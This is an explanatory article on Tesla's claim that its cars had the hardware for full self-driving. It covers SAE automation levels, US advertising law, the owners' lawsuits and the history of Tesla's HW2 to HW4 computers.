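# "Full self-driving hardware": what carmakers claim, what the cars can do, and how buyers read the words

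## What do hardware, software and self-driving mean in a car advertisement?

Since 2016 some carmakers have told buyers that a new car already has the hardware for full self-driving, although the software on sale still needs a driver to watch the road. Tesla made this claim from 2016 to 2024, longer than any rival, and has faced the most litigation over it. Tesla also sells an option, first called "Full Self-Driving Capability" and later "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

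A hardware claim is a statement that a car has the physical equipment for self-driving, whatever its software can do today. Such a claim could be accurate about a car that cannot drive itself, so the wording raises an engineering question as well as a legal one.

### Hardware, software, proof and permission

The Tesla Model Y, an electric family car, has hardware for automated driving that consists of cameras that face the road, a computer that processes their images, and steering and brakes that the computer can operate. Some other carmakers add radar, which measures distance with radio waves, or lidar, which uses laser pulses. The factory installs these parts, and changing them later requires a workshop.

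The software is the driving program that runs on the computer. Tesla updates it over the air, meaning wirelessly, so a car can gain new abilities without a change to its hardware. In October 2020 Tesla added new driving software to some customers' cars. The software could park, stay in a lane, cruise on highways and stop at red lights, but Fortune (2020) reported that it did not make the cars self-driving.

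The standards body SAE International writes the vocabulary that most of the industry uses. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software "collectively capable" of doing all the driving. By that definition, cameras and a computer without a finished program are not yet a self-driving system. A claim that a car has self-driving hardware is therefore partly a forecast that the maker's engineers will write a program that drives unaided, that the program will fit on the car's computer, and that the car's sensors will give it enough information. There may be good reasons for the forecast, but nobody can check it by running the car until the program exists.

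The forecast also depends on where the car is supposed to drive. SAE points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed courses, where barriers keep everything else out. Driving on open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder. So "the hardware for self-driving" has no definite meaning until the maker names the roads and conditions.

Two Model Ys can differ a great deal in what their software can do. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers around a limited area of Austin, Texas, in about 20 Model Ys piloted "in part" by its software (Ecarma, 2025, *Tesla is in the kiddie pool*). That software is called "Full Self Driving (Unsupervised)" (*Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes). Bryant Walker Smith, a University of South Carolina law professor who specialises in automated driving, disputed Tesla's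 account of the launch. Whoever was right, an owner elsewhere with the supervised version cannot infer from a ride in Austin what their own car will do.

Even if the hardware is adequate and the software is finished, somebody still has to show that the combination is safe. Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, a reply to US senators, writes that directly establishing the safety of one system takes millions of miles of real-world driving. He proposes that regulators judge the company's trustworthiness in the meantime, as the best available proxy. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he adds that no single test, certification or approval can settle the matter, because cars stay on the road for decades. CalBike, a Californian cycling group, proposes in *A bike-first standard for "self-driving" claims* that a maker should meet a high,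 publicly verified standard of safety around cyclists before implying that its car can drive independently.

Self-driving also requires permission, which varies from place to place. Smith told the senators that US states can order unsafe vehicles off their roads, and that some developers have preferred California for the certainty they see in its rules while others have preferred Texas for its flexibility. In China, a company must negotiate with each city where it wants to run automated cars without a safety driver. So even a working, well-tested system might let its owner look away from the road in one place but not in another.

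### Where driver assistance ends

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels by how the person and the system divide the work while a feature is switched on.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver |
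| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving in stated conditions | The system; the user must be ready to take over when it prompts |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving in stated conditions, and stops safely without help | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical human driver could | The system |

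Self-driving begins at Level 3. SAE uses "Driver Assistance" only for Level 1, but lawyers, reporters and carmakers commonly use the phrase for Level 2 as well, which includes the package Tesla sells to car owners. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a page on Smith's site that explains SAE's terms in plain language, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Level 3 is the awkward case because the user may stop watching but may not fall asleep.

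The levels describe features, not whole cars. One car might have a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and Level 1 cruise control for everywhere else. A feature's level depends on how the maker designed it, not on how someone uses it, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver.

SAE International says that no set of tests can establish a feature's level. The maker assigns the level according to the role it intends for the human. A Level 2 system that goes a month without a mistake is still Level 2 as long as the maker expects the driver to supervise. Putting a test driver behind the wheel does not turn an unfinished Level 4 system into a Level 2 one. A high level does not certify that a feature is safe, because SAE's levels classify features without judging their performance.

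This is a problem for a company that sells a Level 2 system and says publicly that its goal is self-driving. Smith (2021) argued in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that Tesla was in effect testing an unfinished automated system on California's roads, and that the state's testing rules applied even though a human was driving. By his argument, a company that presents its software as self-driving still in development must follow the rules for testing such software.

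The word "full" is also ambiguous. The nearest SAE term to "full self-driving" is Level 5, "Full Driving Automation", which means the car can drive anywhere, in any weather and at any time of day that a competent human could. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, are Level 4, so a buyer who took "full" literally would expect more from a privately owned car than Waymo's taxis offer. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, explains why the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is so hard.

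Few buyers will work any of this out from the SAE level numbers. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme. They found that people do consider the levels when deciding which car to buy, but that the scheme isn't clear enough to its audience. They want it revised but concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. A revision may come, since the international standards body ISO lists its edition of the same text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for one.

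### What the trade means by "self-driving"

"Self-driving" is not an SAE term, so its meaning has to come from usage. Smith (2025), in the Drake Law Review article *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, finds a broad consensus among developers and regulators of vehicle technology that the term correctly refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. In SAE's scheme, that means Level 3 and above. Smith includes Tesla in this consensus, so the company would find it hard to argue that it used the term in a looser trade sense.

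Smith has a stake in the question because he served as an expert witness for California's Department of Motor Vehicles in its case against Tesla, according to *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*, a notice from Stanford CIS, the Stanford Law School centre he is affiliated with. Other specialists are less sure that "self-driving" has such a clear meaning. SAE advises against using the word at all because people apply it to cars with no driver present, to cars whose user is not driving, and to cars in which a system does any part of the driving. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, treats it as a synonym for "automated" and objects that it does not indicate which level a car has reached. Waymo (2021) renamed its public education campaign "Let's Talk Autonomous Driving", preferring "autonomous" to "self-driving"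 for its own driverless technology.

These objections weaken Smith's finding less than they seem to. SAE and Fernández Llorca describe how loosely people talk, while Smith's claim is about correct use among those who build and regulate the systems. Waymo's decision to stop using "self-driving" gives him some support, since a company with driverless cars would have little reason to drop the word unless others were using it too loosely. Still, there is a gap between what specialists agree the word means and what a car buyer takes it to mean, and advertising law is concerned with the buyer's understanding.

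### When an advertisement misleads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement, and the FTC (2016) restated it. A seller's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The agency does not have to prove that an advertisement actually fooled anyone.

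A reasonable consumer need not be an expert, but not every misreading is reasonable. The FTC gives the example of Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere can use the name without being deceptive. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a seller whose words have several reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. Suppose some buyers take "the hardware for full self-driving" to mean only that the car has certain parts, while others take it to mean that the car will drive itself after an update. If the second reading is reasonable but false, the seller is liable even if the first is true.

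The FTC also judges the advertisement as a whole, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct it either, for the same reason. A seller who first attracts a buyer with a deceptive claim may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

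A literally true sentence can mislead if it implies something it does not state, or if the seller leaves out a fact the buyer needs to understand it correctly. A car may have the cameras and the computer, but whether the seller should have added that the software did not yet exist, or that nobody had shown the computer to be sufficient, depends on what reasonable buyers would otherwise assume. The FTC can sometimes determine what buyers would assume from the advertisement alone, and in other cases it asks for outside evidence of how consumers understand the words.

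A claim is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and so is information about safety, cost or the central characteristics of a product. When the FTC needs evidence of materiality, it can rely on a higher price for the version with the advertised feature, which is easy to find when a carmaker sells self-driving as a separate paid option.

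Advertisers usually defend disputed claims as puffery. The FTC generally leaves alone obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, as well as honest opinions whose source and limits they understand. But it rejected the defence for a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because in context the phrase made the seller's other claims more believable. An opinion is also open to challenge if the speaker does not honestly hold it, or if listeners reasonably take it as a statement of fact. "The future of driving" would probably pass as puffery, but a statement that a particular car contains the equipment for a particular capability looks much more like fact. The FTC is also slower to act over cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, whereas cars are expensive, bought rarely and hard to judge.

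The federal statute does not let individual buyers sue, so they turn to state law. California has three general statutes. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The False Advertising Law covers statements that the seller knew or should have known were untrue or misleading. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act lists forbidden practices, including claiming that goods have characteristics or uses they lack. Courts apply a reasonable-consumer test under all three, and a true statement can violate them if it is likely to deceive.

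California also has a rule specifically for cars. Section 24011.5 of its Vehicle Code forbids makers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car drives itself. Because the rule covers descriptions of the feature, a claim about the cameras and computer already in the car arguably falls outside it, and only the general statutes would apply to that claim.

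## What have carmakers claimed about self-driving hardware?

On 19 October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a press conference that "all cars exiting the factory have hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". The quotation comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit by Tesla owners. Musk mentioned cameras and computing power, said that about 2,000 such cars were shipping each week, and said he meant "driver-less capability". Level 5 is SAE's highest level, so his claim covered driving in any place or weather.

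Musk had come close to this claim before October 2016. In December 2015 he told Fortune "we have all the pieces" for self-driving, and in June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". Both remarks appear in *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Migliaccio & Rathod filed for a Kentucky owner. But "pieces" could have meant parts that Tesla knew how to buy or techniques that its engineers had worked out, whereas the October 2016 claim was about the cars customers were then ordering.

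On the same day, Tesla published a blog post titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware", which survives as a reprint in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016). According to the passage Teslarati reproduced, the equipment included eight cameras with a 360-degree view and a range of up to 250 metres, twelve ultrasonic sensors to detect nearby objects, and a forward radar that Tesla said could see through heavy rain, fog and dust.

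The press did not always keep Tesla's distinction between hardware and everything else. Fehrenbacher (2016) wrote of new hardware, but the headline, *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, used only "tech", which can also include software. CleanTechnica's writer was more careful, and expected drivers to hand over control "when that time comes".

The Drive reported that Tesla would initially limit several features of Autopilot, its basic driver assistance, on the new cars while it calibrated the equipment, then switch them on over the air. These features included automatic emergency braking, lane holding and active cruise control. So the first people to buy "full self-driving hardware" had to wait for functions that ordinary driver assistance already offered.

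### How Tesla repeated the claim

Early the next morning Tesla released a video of a car driving itself. Korosec (2016), in *Watch What Tesla's Fully Autonomous Future Looks Like*, said it illustrated where the company was headed. Tesla's commentary on the video included the line "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

The longest-running version of the claim was on Tesla's Autopilot page, which stated from October 2016 until August 2024 that all Tesla's cars, the Model 3 among them, "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", and that they would drive far more safely than a person. The same sentence appeared at times on the pages for the Model S and Model X. *Ethical Implications* (Vincent, 2018), a student paper on Autopilot, quotes it under the heading "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". The paper also cites a statement by the US road-safety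 regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that no vehicle then on sale was self-driving, and concludes that Tesla's marketing was incorrect. That conclusion doesn't quite follow for the hardware sentence, because the regulator was describing what cars could do and Tesla was describing what they contained.

It is harder to tell how many buyers saw the sentence. Tesla runs no television or magazine advertisements and has no independent dealers, so its website is the main place for customers to read about its cars. According to Tesla, the site had over 11 million visitors in December 2019, but the Autopilot page had about 14,000 and the blog post about 1,000. Tesla argued from these figures that few customers had seen the claim. The court was not persuaded, because many people visit a carmaker's site without considering a self-driving package, and those about to spend thousands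 of dollars on one are likely to read the page that describes it. The figures also leave out the Model S and Model X pages and most of 2017. The court's inference is sensible for buyers as a group, although it can't show that any particular buyer read the sentence.

Tesla also told current and prospective owners in a November 2016 newsletter that its cars "now have full self-driving hardware", and linked this to "a rapidly expanding set of new Autopilot features". This was a weaker claim than the one on its website, since new features would not necessarily allow a car to operate without a driver. Musk repeated the stronger claim on an earnings call on 3 May 2017, when he told investors that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the sensors and computing power "required for at least level 4 to level 5 autonomy".

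Less than three weeks later, on 21 May 2017, he gave the shortest version of the claim. Someone on Twitter asked about a coast-to-coast drive that he had promised to demonstrate, and he replied that it was still on for the end of the year: "Just software limited". He added that any Tesla with HW2, the equipment announced in October 2016, would be able to do it. The reply drew only about 300 engagements, so it can't have reached many buyers directly. But it shows that, under the hardware claim, an owner needs nothing more than a software update.

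Tesla made the same claim to its shareholders in annual reports that Musk signed in February 2018 and February 2019. In passages quoted by Migliaccio & Rathod, the company said it had fitted every car since October 2016 with the "hardware needed for full self-driving capability".

On a call with analysts in late 2017, Musk gave two caveats that the sentence on the Autopilot page did not include. Electrek's *Elon Musk hints at a new Tesla Autopilot hardware announcement?* quotes him as confident of "approximately human level autonomy" with the current hardware, but he left open what level of reliability regulators would accept. According to Inverse, he also said a computer upgrade might be necessary to meet regulatory requirements.

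Between October 2016 and late 2017, the claims varied in how much driving the car would do and how safely it would do it. At the press conference the target was Level 5. On the website it was "full self-driving in almost all circumstances", which is Level 4 in SAE's terms, and on the May 2017 call it was somewhere between the two. In October 2016 Musk spoke of a car at least twice as safe as a human driver, while the website described its safety as "substantially greater" than a human's. By late 2017 he was claiming only roughly human safety. These differences matter because a computer that can match a human driver on a dry motorway might fall well short of being twice as safe on every road in the country.

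Tesla also changed the hardware while keeping the same sentence on its Autopilot page. Migliaccio & Rathod date Hardware 2.5 to August 2017, HW3 to April 2019 and HW4 to January 2023, though the court's order puts HW3 in 2021. Customers in 2017 and 2023 therefore read the same assurance about different computers and cameras. That assurance cannot have been equally well founded for all of them, and in April 2026 Musk told investors that HW3 could not manage unsupervised driving.

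### The sentence beside it

Throughout the period, Tesla's Autopilot page also included some version of the qualifier that self-driving functionality was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval, which may vary widely by jurisdiction".

An attentive reader would have understood from this that the car would not drive itself on delivery, because software, testing and permission were still outstanding. The qualifier did not mention hardware, so it arguably strengthened the hardware claim by leaving it as the only unconditional part of the offer. The court took a similar view when Tesla relied on the qualifier in its defence. It reasoned that a customer can believe both that the car has the necessary hardware and that the function will arrive only after regulators approve it.

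The word "validation" could easily have led a reader to suppose that Tesla had written the driving program and was now testing it, since engineers validate a thing that exists by checking that it does what it should. In fact, the program that would drive unaided did not exist. The mention of regulators may have encouraged the same belief. In a blog post of July 2016, Musk had described what owners would be able to do "when true self-driving is approved by regulators", which makes approval sound like the last obstacle. The owners suing Tesla have since produced evidence that the company never applied to California for approval to deploy a system at Level 3 or above. The questions the court left for trial include whether the qualifier led customers to blame regulators for a technical delay.

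In Tesla's favour, its manuals and contracts described the technology as driver assistance that did not replace the driver. But those documents cover what the car does today, so they don't address claims about what its hardware could let it do later.

### What Tesla sold with the claim

Every new Tesla came with the hardware, but using more than its basic functions cost extra. From late 2016, Tesla offered Enhanced Autopilot for $5,000 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for a further $3,000. Thomas LoSavio, the lead plaintiff in the owners' lawsuit, paid for both in early 2017 with his new Model S. He says that he had seen the hardware claim on the website and in the newsletter, and that he expected the self-driving software within a year or two.

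In the form that the court described in 2025, Enhanced Autopilot consisted of four features:

- Autopark, which parks the car;
- Dumb Summon, which moves it in and out of a tight space;
- Actually Smart Summon, which brings it across a car park to its owner;
- Navigate on Autopilot, for highways.

The FSD package included all of these features, plus recognition of stop signs and traffic lights and automatic steering on city streets. All of them are driver-assistance features.

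Tesla added many of these features after the first customers had paid. According to Migliaccio & Rathod, who are arguing the owners' side, Enhanced Autopilot at first provided most or all of the functions in the more expensive package. The extra $3,000 mainly bought a right to the self-driving software once it arrived, and possibly early access to test versions. If so, the second package had little value in 2017 unless the hardware claim was true. The value of Enhanced Autopilot depended much less on that claim, and the court excluded buyers of that package alone from the lawsuit because parking features don't need a car capable of full self-driving.

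In 2019 Tesla reorganised its packages, making basic Autopilot standard and no longer selling Enhanced Autopilot separately, although it brought that option back between 2022 and 2024. *Tesla FSD Cost and Price Increase History* (Armstrong) lists the FSD package at $5,000 in April 2019. By June 2020 the Kentucky owner paid $7,000. In January 2022 Musk gave US owners about a week's notice of a 20% increase to $12,000, which *Tesla fans start to doubt Elon Musk after latest price hike* (Hetzner, 2022) reported had frustrated even admirers. The price peaked at $15,000 in North America in September 2022.

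Musk justified the price by saying that the software would become more valuable as it improved. According to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Purchase Option Dies February 14* (2026), he told owners that their cars were "appreciating assets" because they would one day earn money as robotaxis. *Tesla leans harder into discounts, slashing Full Self-Driving price* (Hull and Vercoe, 2024) reports that Tesla later cut the price from $12,000 to $8,000, in April 2024. LoSavio had paid the same $8,000 for both options seven years earlier. Tesla also halved the monthly subscription, which it had introduced as an alternative to buying, from $199 to $99.

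Tesla charged FSD subscribers with older cars for a newer computer, although it had claimed their cars already had the necessary hardware. The upgrade cost them $1,500, and later $1,000, while owners who had bought the FSD package got it free. Electrek's *Tesla deletes its blog post stating all cars have self-driving hardware* objected that the subscribers had already paid for that hardware when they bought their cars.

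Tesla stopped selling its Full Self-Driving (FSD) package outright after 14 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Until then customers could pay $8,000 once or $99 a month, which takes almost seven years to add up to $8,000. The one-time price bought current features and a stake in future ones. Future software matters less to monthly subscribers, who can cancel if it doesn't improve, although it may still affect which car they buy. According to Tesla's October 2026 figures, reported in Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*, three quarters of new cars delivered in North America in the previous quarter included a subscription, up from 55% a quarter earlier, and there were 1.74 million subscribers worldwide.

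### Five kinds of claim

A carmaker can make several kinds of claims about automated driving, and each needs different evidence to support it. Tesla has at some time made all five kinds below, so the examples use its own words.

| Kind of claim | Example from Tesla | What would show whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The system's name | "Full Self-Driving Capability" | What buyers take the name to mean, compared with what the system does |
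| What the system does now | The software "can drive your Tesla vehicle almost anywhere" under supervision (website, February 2026) | Driving the car |
| Sufficient hardware | Cars "have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" (website, 2016 to 2024) | A finished program that drives safely unaided on that hardware |
| Future software | The owner need only "get in and tell your car where to go" (website, about 2017 to 2019) | The arrival of the software |
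| A timetable or demonstration | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 (Musk, October 2016) | The date, or a look at how the company staged the demonstration |

Customers can check a claim about what a car does now by taking a test drive, and they can check a promised date once it passes. Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to provide the cross-country drive. In May 2019 Musk was still promising one for that year, and said that everyone with the FSD package would be able to do the same. In its *Class Action Complaint* (2022), another filing for Tesla owners, Bottini & Bottini counts a new promise of this sort in every year since 2016, often with a year-end deadline. The most recent target is more modest. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla now expects owners' cars to drive unsupervised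 by the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its taxi fleet and within that fleet's limited areas.

Claims about hardware and future software can go unrefuted for much longer. Tesla's missed cross-country deadline did not show that the cars lacked the necessary hardware, since the engineers might simply have needed more time with the software. Musk had already given that explanation with the words "Just software limited." Each missed deadline is still some evidence against the hardware claim, because inadequate sensors or computing power could also be the cause. A customer has no good way to tell from outside which explanation is right.

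Tesla's video of October 2016 showed a car driving itself, so the court dismissed the part of the lawsuit that rested on the video alone, although the owners allege that the car drove badly. The video supports the claim that Tesla could make one car drive itself on one route, but it is much weaker evidence that a customer's car could do the same on an ordinary day.

The five kinds of claim often appear together. From about 2017 to 2019, Tesla put the package's name, the hardware sentence and a description of future journeys on a single page of its website. Tesla said the car would find its way through city streets without lane markings, handle complex junctions, and consult the owner's calendar if given no destination. Both complaints quote this passage. It is in the future tense, but the hardware sentence is in the present, so a reader who already has the equipment might reasonably think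 they only have to wait for the rest.

Nvidia, which then supplied the chip for Tesla's driving computer, also made a hardware claim in October 2017, when it presented the Drive PX Pegasus as the first AI chip capable of Level 5. Inverse noted at the time that Tesla's cars did not have such an advanced chip. If Nvidia was right, the computers in Tesla's cars fell short of Level 5, although Musk had said a year earlier that they were ready for it. But Nvidia had a new chip to sell, and "capable of Level 5" is as hard to verify for a chip as it is for a car.

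### What Tesla has claimed since August 2024

In August 2024 Tesla removed the sentence from its Autopilot page and deleted the blog post of October 2016. Electrek and Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla had removed every blog post from before 2019, including Musk's first "master plan" for the company. The removal of the sentence is therefore stronger evidence of a change of mind than the deletion of the post, since Tesla was still using the Autopilot page to sell the package. Electrek found no statement from Tesla confirming or withdrawing the old promise. Around this time Tesla also added "(Supervised)" to the package's name in the United States. Electrek argued that Tesla had clearly promised unsupervised driving to owners who bought between 2016 and the name change, and that later buyers would find such a promise harder to prove.

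Tesla (2025) used new wording in October 2025, when it told shareholders in a quarterly update that "every Tesla vehicle delivered today is designed for autonomy". Electrek's *Tesla changes 'all cars have self-driving hardware' wording as HW3 lawsuits loom* (2025) emphasized the change, with some reason, because "designed for" describes the engineers' aim and can be accurate even if they missed it. Electrek is a severe critic of Tesla, and its suggestion that the company chose the words with the lawsuits in mind is a guess. The sentence was addressed to investors, so it may not have influenced many car buyers.

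By February 2026, Tesla's customer pages no longer made the hardware claim. On *The Future of Transport*, Tesla stated that its current features "do not make the vehicle autonomous" and tied autonomous driving to a future product, "Full Self-Driving (Unsupervised)". On *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it said the features depended on "development and regulatory approval". This was franker than the earlier phrase "software validation" because Tesla was acknowledging that development was unfinished. Tesla also warned there that the available features may vary with the car's hardware, which its 2016 offer had presented without qualification.

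Part of the old claim remains in the name of a component. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*, Tesla tells owners that they can subscribe if their car has "Full Self-Driving computer 3.0 or 4.0". Version 3.0 is HW3, which Musk has said cannot drive unsupervised. An owner who sees the full name in the car's specification might think it describes what the computer can do.

Tesla's documents for investors now contain similar warnings. A footnote in its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that drivers must supervise its driving software and that the software doesn't make the car autonomous. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company has stopped using the name there. Meanwhile, Tesla has begun to sell autonomy as a product in its own right. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender,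 2026) reports that buyers of the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, must take a $299 monthly "Autonomy Subscription", three times the price of the supervised package.

On 22 November 2026, a user on X asked Elon Musk when AI5, Tesla's next chip, would reach new cars. Musk replied that AI5 would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that cars would stay with AI4, also called HW4, which he said was "enough to solve superhuman driving". Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, read this as advice to customers not to wait for AI5. Tesla says AI5 has about ten times the computing power of AI4.

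Musk's claim is essentially the one from 2016, that the cars on sale already have the hardware they need, will drive better than a human, and are only waiting for the software. He made it in a reply on social media, not on a sales page, but news sites in Brazil and Pakistan reported it within a day or so. Unlike the 2016 claim, it covers only cars with HW4. TecStudio's *Tesla mantém carros no AI4 enquanto direciona chip AI5 ao robô Optimus* (2026) reported that there was no date for an upgrade for owners of older cars.

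## Did the cars have the hardware that the claim said they had?

Tesla said that HW2, HW2.5 and HW3 were each enough for full self-driving. It later replaced the HW2 and HW2.5 computers of customers who had bought the FSD package, and in April 2026 Musk told investors that HW3 could not drive unsupervised either. Judging by Tesla's own conduct and statements, the hardware claim was false for all three versions. In November 2026 Musk said that HW4 was enough. It is not yet clear whether he is right, but Tesla's driverless taxis in Texas are better evidence than it had for any earlier version.

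### What it would take to prove the claim

A hardware claim is true if the right software could make the car drive itself without any change to its parts. A single program would prove the claim if it ran on the car's own computer and cameras, drove without human supervision, and was as safe as the maker had promised. The claim would then be true of every identical car, including those built years earlier.

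The claim that a car has the hardware for full self-driving is much harder to disprove than to prove, because the maker can always blame the software, and a critic would have to show that no program could ever work on that equipment. The maker is usually the first to know if the claim is false, because its engineers can see how fast their programs are growing and how much capacity the computer has left. Tesla's own statements about HW3 therefore carry more weight than anything its critics have said.

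Proof of the claim also has to come from a car that still has its original hardware. Suppose a car can drive itself only after Tesla replaces its computer with a newer one for free. The owner may have got everything they paid for, but the car was sold without the hardware it needed, so the original claim was false.

### The case for cameras and later software

Tesla's bet on cameras was reasonable. People drive mostly by sight, and road engineers design signs, lane markings and traffic lights for human eyes. If a person can drive with two eyes, eight cameras covering every direction ought to collect enough information for a good enough program to drive. Cameras are also cheap, so a carmaker can fit them to every car it sells.

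Fitting the equipment early also lets a carmaker collect data for its software from customers' cars. On Tesla's April 2026 earnings call, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that customers had driven nearly 10 billion miles with the FSD package and that Tesla used the fleet's data to judge safety (Alvarez 2026, *Full Transcript*). The version for the Netherlands had the same architecture and training procedure as the American one, with more European data. On this view, a car's driving ability comes from data and training, and the car needs only enough cameras and computing power to run the resulting software.

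The weak point of the claim is "enough computing power". The comparison with human drivers supports using cameras as sensors, but it doesn't show how powerful the computer must be. In October 2016 Tesla had no program that could drive unaided, so it could not know how much memory or processing such a program would need. The evidence would have allowed Tesla to say that it expected the equipment to be sufficient and would replace it if not. Tesla later took roughly this approach with its first FSD buyers.

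The comparison is also imperfect for cameras, because it assumes that they see as much as a driver does. Tesla advertised 360-degree vision in 2016, but it later gave HW4's cameras wider fields of view, partly to remedy blind spots, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which drew on the owners' engineering expert.

### The versions of the hardware

The table lists the hardware Tesla has fitted since 2016. Memory bandwidth, which turned out to be the critical figure, is how fast a chip can read data from its memory, measured here in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

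| Version | In new cars from | Computer and sensors | Replacement for buyers of the FSD package |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW2 | October 2016 | Eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, forward radar | Free HW3 computer |
| HW2.5 | August 2017 | A revision of HW2 | Free HW3 computer |
| HW3 | 2019 | Bandwidth of 68 GB/s per chip by design, about 28 in practice; 1.2-megapixel cameras | None by early December 2026 |
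| HW4 (AI4) | 2023 | Bandwidth of 224 GB/s per chip; 16 GB of memory per chip; 5-megapixel cameras with a wider view | None offered |
| AI4.5 | January 2026 | Apparently three chips instead of two | None offered |
| AI4 Plus | Planned for mid-2027 | 32 GB of memory per chip; about 10% more computing power and bandwidth | None offered |

HW3 almost certainly dates from 2019, not 2021 as the court said. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) notes that Tesla published the computer's specifications at an investor event in 2019, and Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla* (2026) says that Tesla began installing it early that year. The Kentucky owner's lawyers give April 2019. Someone who ordered a Tesla in 2020 therefore most likely received HW3 and is among the owners still waiting for a replacement.

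HW4 came out in 2023, but WinFuture reports that Tesla's German factory kept installing HW3 until spring 2024. A European customer that year could read on Tesla's website that every car had the hardware needed, and then receive a car with a computer that Tesla had already superseded.

Sources disagree about HW4's memory bandwidth. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) gives about 384 GB/s, while reports from December 2026 give 224 GB/s per chip. The lower figure fits better with Musk's statement that month that Tesla had designed HW3 to have about a third of HW4's bandwidth. A third of 224 GB/s is about 75 GB/s, close to the 68 GB/s that Tesla published for HW3 in 2019, whereas a third of 384 GB/s is 128 GB/s.

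Reports also conflict on whether Tesla has shipped AI4.5. Electrek reported in January 2026 that Tesla had begun shipping it, without an announcement, in Model Ys from its factory in Fremont, California. WinFuture describes it as a planned chip that Tesla has reportedly cancelled because of problems with memory bandwidth.

### Musk's admission about HW3

In January 2025, on Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024, Musk said the company would have to replace the HW3 computers of customers who had bought the FSD package. The court quotes him as saying that this would be "painful and difficult", and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package". Electrek (2025) dates the remark to January, while the court places it on a "2024 earnings call", presumably because the call covered a 2024 quarter.

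Tesla then backed away from the admission. Ten months later it had not announced a plan for the replacements, and in October 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors, "We've not completely given up on hardware 3." Owners therefore could not tell whether the company thought their cars were adequate.

According to Alvarez's transcript of the April 2026 call, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve Unsupervised FSD", though Tesla had once thought it would. He said buyers of the package could either get a discounted trade-in for a car with HW4 or have Tesla replace their car's computer and cameras. Tesla would set up "micro-factories" in major cities to do the replacements, because its service centres would be too slow. Over time, he said, it would make sense to convert every HW3 car.

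By early December 2026 the micro-factories had not appeared, but HW3 owners did get new software. On the April call Elluswamy had promised them a "distilled" version of V14, the release that HW4 cars were then using. Engineers distill a neural network by training a smaller one to imitate it, which saves memory but loses some ability. Tesla began sending out the result, V14 Lite, in June. On the July call, however, Tesla gave no timetable for new computers and did not commit to providing them, according to the Turkish news site Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026).

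On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla did not answer a shareholder question about when HW3 owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Shareholders can submit and vote on questions before each call, and this one ranked fifth, with 557 votes. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company took nine questions, including some that ranked lower.

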